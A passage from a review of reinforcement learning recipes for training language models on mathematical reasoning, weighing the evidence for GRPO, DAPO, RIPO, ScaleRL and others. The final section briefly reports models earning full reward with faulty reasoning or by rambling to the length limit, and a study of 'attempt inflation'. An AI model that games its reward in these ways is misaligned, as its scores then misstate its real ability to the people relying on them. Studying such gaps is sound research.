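Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques that had worked on base models: weighting every token equally, and normalising advantages with the group's mean but the whole batch's standard deviation. The result, Lite PPO, beat both GRPO and the more complex DAPO. But they had picked the two techniques using the same models and benchmarks, which favours Lite PPO. Their published configuration lists one seed, and they acknowledge that other model families may behave differently.

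The choice of algorithm can also matter less than the length of the run. *TIER* (2026) compared GRPO, a batch-normalised version of GRPO, and DAPO for training an 8-billion-parameter model to use software tools. All three ended with high rewards, but GRPO stayed at about 0.72 to 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400 and approached 0.9. A comparison at step 350 would have suggested that GRPO had stopped improving. *TIER* concludes that the reward design drives performance, but this experiment changed only the algorithm. It shows that the algorithm made little difference to the final reward, and doesn't measure the effect of the reward design.

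### A simple recipe trained for longer

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether complex recipes are necessary. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with GRPO, no KL penalty and DAPO's higher clipping bound, and kept every setting fixed throughout. One model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests, against 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which was trained in nine stages. The other averaged 64.3%, against 63.8% for QuestA, which adds hints to the training problems.

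They estimate that their recipe used at most half as much compute as these rivals. The estimate is rough because it counts every response at its maximum length. The leads in accuracy are small, and the recipes also differ in training data, so the comparison shows that the simple recipe is competitive but not why.

The result also updates the findings of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Starting from the same DeepSeek model as Open-RS, the simple recipe raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 22.4% to 38.8% over 4,380 steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains on distilled models, even on a test held after the starting model's release.

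Two plausible improvements made He et al.'s training recipe worse. A penalty for overlong responses cut AIME 2024 accuracy from 55% to 50%, and also adding a more lenient answer checker cut it to 45%. Entropy fell by about half with these changes, and He et al. concluded that the changes had suppressed exploration. They report no repeated runs for these changes, but a 10-point loss is large enough to undermine the assumption that techniques from one recipe will help another.

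### Final performance and efficiency

A method can learn quickly and stop improving early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two properties by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, their fits gave a ceiling of 0.610 with a batch size of 768 and 0.645 with 2,048. If both runs start at 0.30, the fitted curves predict these pass rates:

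| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would strongly favour the smaller batch, which has the lower ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tested techniques one at a time on a basic recipe, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and removed them one at a time. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

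Adding techniques to an earlier recipe and removing them from ScaleRL gave different results. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampling and training software, raised the earlier recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO's also raised the ceiling substantially. Yet removing either change from ScaleRL shifted the ceiling by no more than the margin of noise, so a technique's benefit depends on which problems the rest of the recipe already solves.

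The study also shows that default settings can put a competing method at a disadvantage. GSPO did not work well here with its published clipping bounds, but it did with bounds about ten times wider. DAPO's performance ceiling changed with its upper clipping bound, whereas CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. But the paper lists a single learning rate for all its reinforcement learning runs, so part of the difference between objectives may reflect how well that rate suited each.

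Estimates of a method's performance ceiling also need caution. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before the curve flattens. A formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, fitted its data about as well as one with a ceiling. A short run may therefore reveal little about where a method will stop improving. Extrapolating to twice the compute worked well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning.

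### Whether the model gained an ability

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers call this kind of improvement sharpening, and contrast it with expanding the set of problems the model can solve. They usually distinguish the two by measuring pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

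Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the change in pass@$k$ on AIME 2024 for several models:

| Model | Gain at $k=1$ | Gain at $k=5$ | Gain at $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought (reinforcement learning) | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| s1.1-7B (supervised fine-tuning) | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning did not consistently make the models' answers less diverse. The same results contain little evidence of expansion. DeepScaleR's large gain on single attempts almost disappears with ten attempts, as one would expect from sharpening.

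Pass@$k$ also has weaknesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 12% of the time. Memorised answers and a bad prompt for the untrained model can distort the comparison too. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends matching budgets and using partial prompts to check for contamination. It also lists changes in the prompt template, grader and dataset version as sources of false gains.

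### A worked example: RIPO's clipping rule

RIPO, the method that gives rare tokens more room to change, is a good test case because Cai and colleagues claim it has a better clipping rule and report many experiments. They trained three Qwen3 base models and one Llama model, and compared RIPO with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two other variants on seven mathematics competitions. All the methods used the same training problems, with a learning rate of 0.000001, eight updates per batch, 300 steps and no KL penalty.

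The headline gain of 60% over GRPO on AIME 2024 comes from the smallest Qwen model, which scored 18.3% with RIPO and 11.3% with GRPO, a difference of about two questions out of 30. The full tables are more informative:

| Claim | What the tables show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| RIPO beats GRPO | Higher average for all four models, by 2.2 to 10.0 points | How much the gap varies between training runs |
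| RIPO beats other recent rules | Highest average for all four models, by 0.6 to 3.2 points | Whether better-tuned rivals would catch up |
| The clipping rule causes the gain | All methods share the main training settings | Whether GRPO would improve with its own learning rate or clipping bounds |
| RIPO works beyond Qwen | A higher average on Llama, 8.6 against 6.4 | Whether this holds on the hardest tests, where Llama scores near zero |
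| RIPO extends what the model can solve | 60.0% on AIME 2025 with 128 attempts, against 53.3% for GRPO and 16.7% for the base model | Whether a better prompt would raise the base model's score |

RIPO came first for all four models, which would happen only about once in 1,300 tries if all six methods were equally good. This is real evidence for RIPO, but an advantage in tuning would produce the same pattern. Cai and colleagues ran the rivals at their default settings, including the GSPO bounds that worked poorly for Khatri and colleagues. They tested seven settings for RIPO on AIME 2024, which is also one of the seven tests in the main comparison. On the largest model, RIPO's default setting was the best of the seven, at 43.8%. With a tighter symmetric bound, RIPO scored 40.8%, still far above GRPO's 31.7% but slightly below the best rival's 41.7%.

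Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of RIPO's lead over GRPO, because both methods started from the same model and RIPO also led on most of the 2025 competitions. Llama gave too few correct answers on those competitions to add much evidence. Its scores of 0.4% and 0.8% on one of them correspond to one and two correct answers out of 240.

The 8-billion-parameter base model's results look suspicious. It averaged 11.5%, less than the 4-billion-parameter base model's 13.8%, and its AIME 2025 score did not rise between 16 and 128 attempts. A bad prompt or answer format may have lowered its scores, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The tables therefore give much stronger support for the claim that RIPO outperformed GRPO in this setting than for the claim that it exceeded the base model's limits.

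The missing experiments, which would be feasible on the smallest model, are to train each method with several seeds, run a small search over learning rates and clipping bounds for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and choose RIPO's setting on separate problems. A random-reward run is less urgent because the main claim compares two objectives that use the same rewards.

### The case for testing whole recipes

Meeting these standards at large scale takes a lot of compute. Each of Khatri and colleagues' removal experiments took 16,000 GPU-hours. Comparing two objectives at three learning rates, with eight seeds per setting, would take 48 such runs, or 768,000 GPU-hours. That is almost twice the minimum they give for their whole study. By contrast, the 24-seed learning-rate test on the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about half an hour per run.

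Experiments on small models can't entirely replace experiments on large ones, because rankings can change with scale. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports such reversals. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model did best with an upper clipping bound of 1.32 and the 8-billion-parameter model with 1.28. A developer who needs a working model may reasonably adopt a complete recipe that has worked at the right scale, even if nobody knows which parts are necessary.

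Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping parts of ScaleRL that look redundant. Its more precise last layer made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model but improved training on a larger mixture-of-experts model. Small differences in efficiency can also add substantially to the compute needed. The steepness $B$ of the training curve was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If the two curves had the same midpoint and ceiling, DAPO would need 16% more compute than CISPO to make 90% of the eventual gain and 36% more to make 99% of it.

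These arguments justify using a recipe as a whole. They don't justify crediting its success to one component, such as a new clipping rule.

### What the reward leaves unexplained

A reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model reached it, so training on a correct answer with faulty reasoning reinforces the faulty steps too. Liu and colleagues found models that gave correct true-or-false answers after faulty reasoning, so they removed many such questions from the training data. They also found responses that earned full reward despite rambling until the length limit after reaching the right answer.

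A rising score can also come with changes that the score does not measure. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* examines attempt inflation, in which a trained model attempts more questions. It also examines the effects on the model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and its willingness to decline to answer.

Explanations based on other training curves need the same caution. Cai and colleagues and He and colleagues both link better performance to entropy that stays moderate, because a more varied policy explores more. But Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, even though the larger batch did much better on downstream tests. Entropy may still matter in some runs, but a measure can track the reward without causing it to rise.

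Testing an explanation requires changing the suspected cause directly, as Shao and colleagues did when they prompted the untrained Qwen model to use Python. Accuracy rose, which is much better evidence that writing code helped than the fact that code use and accuracy rose together during training.
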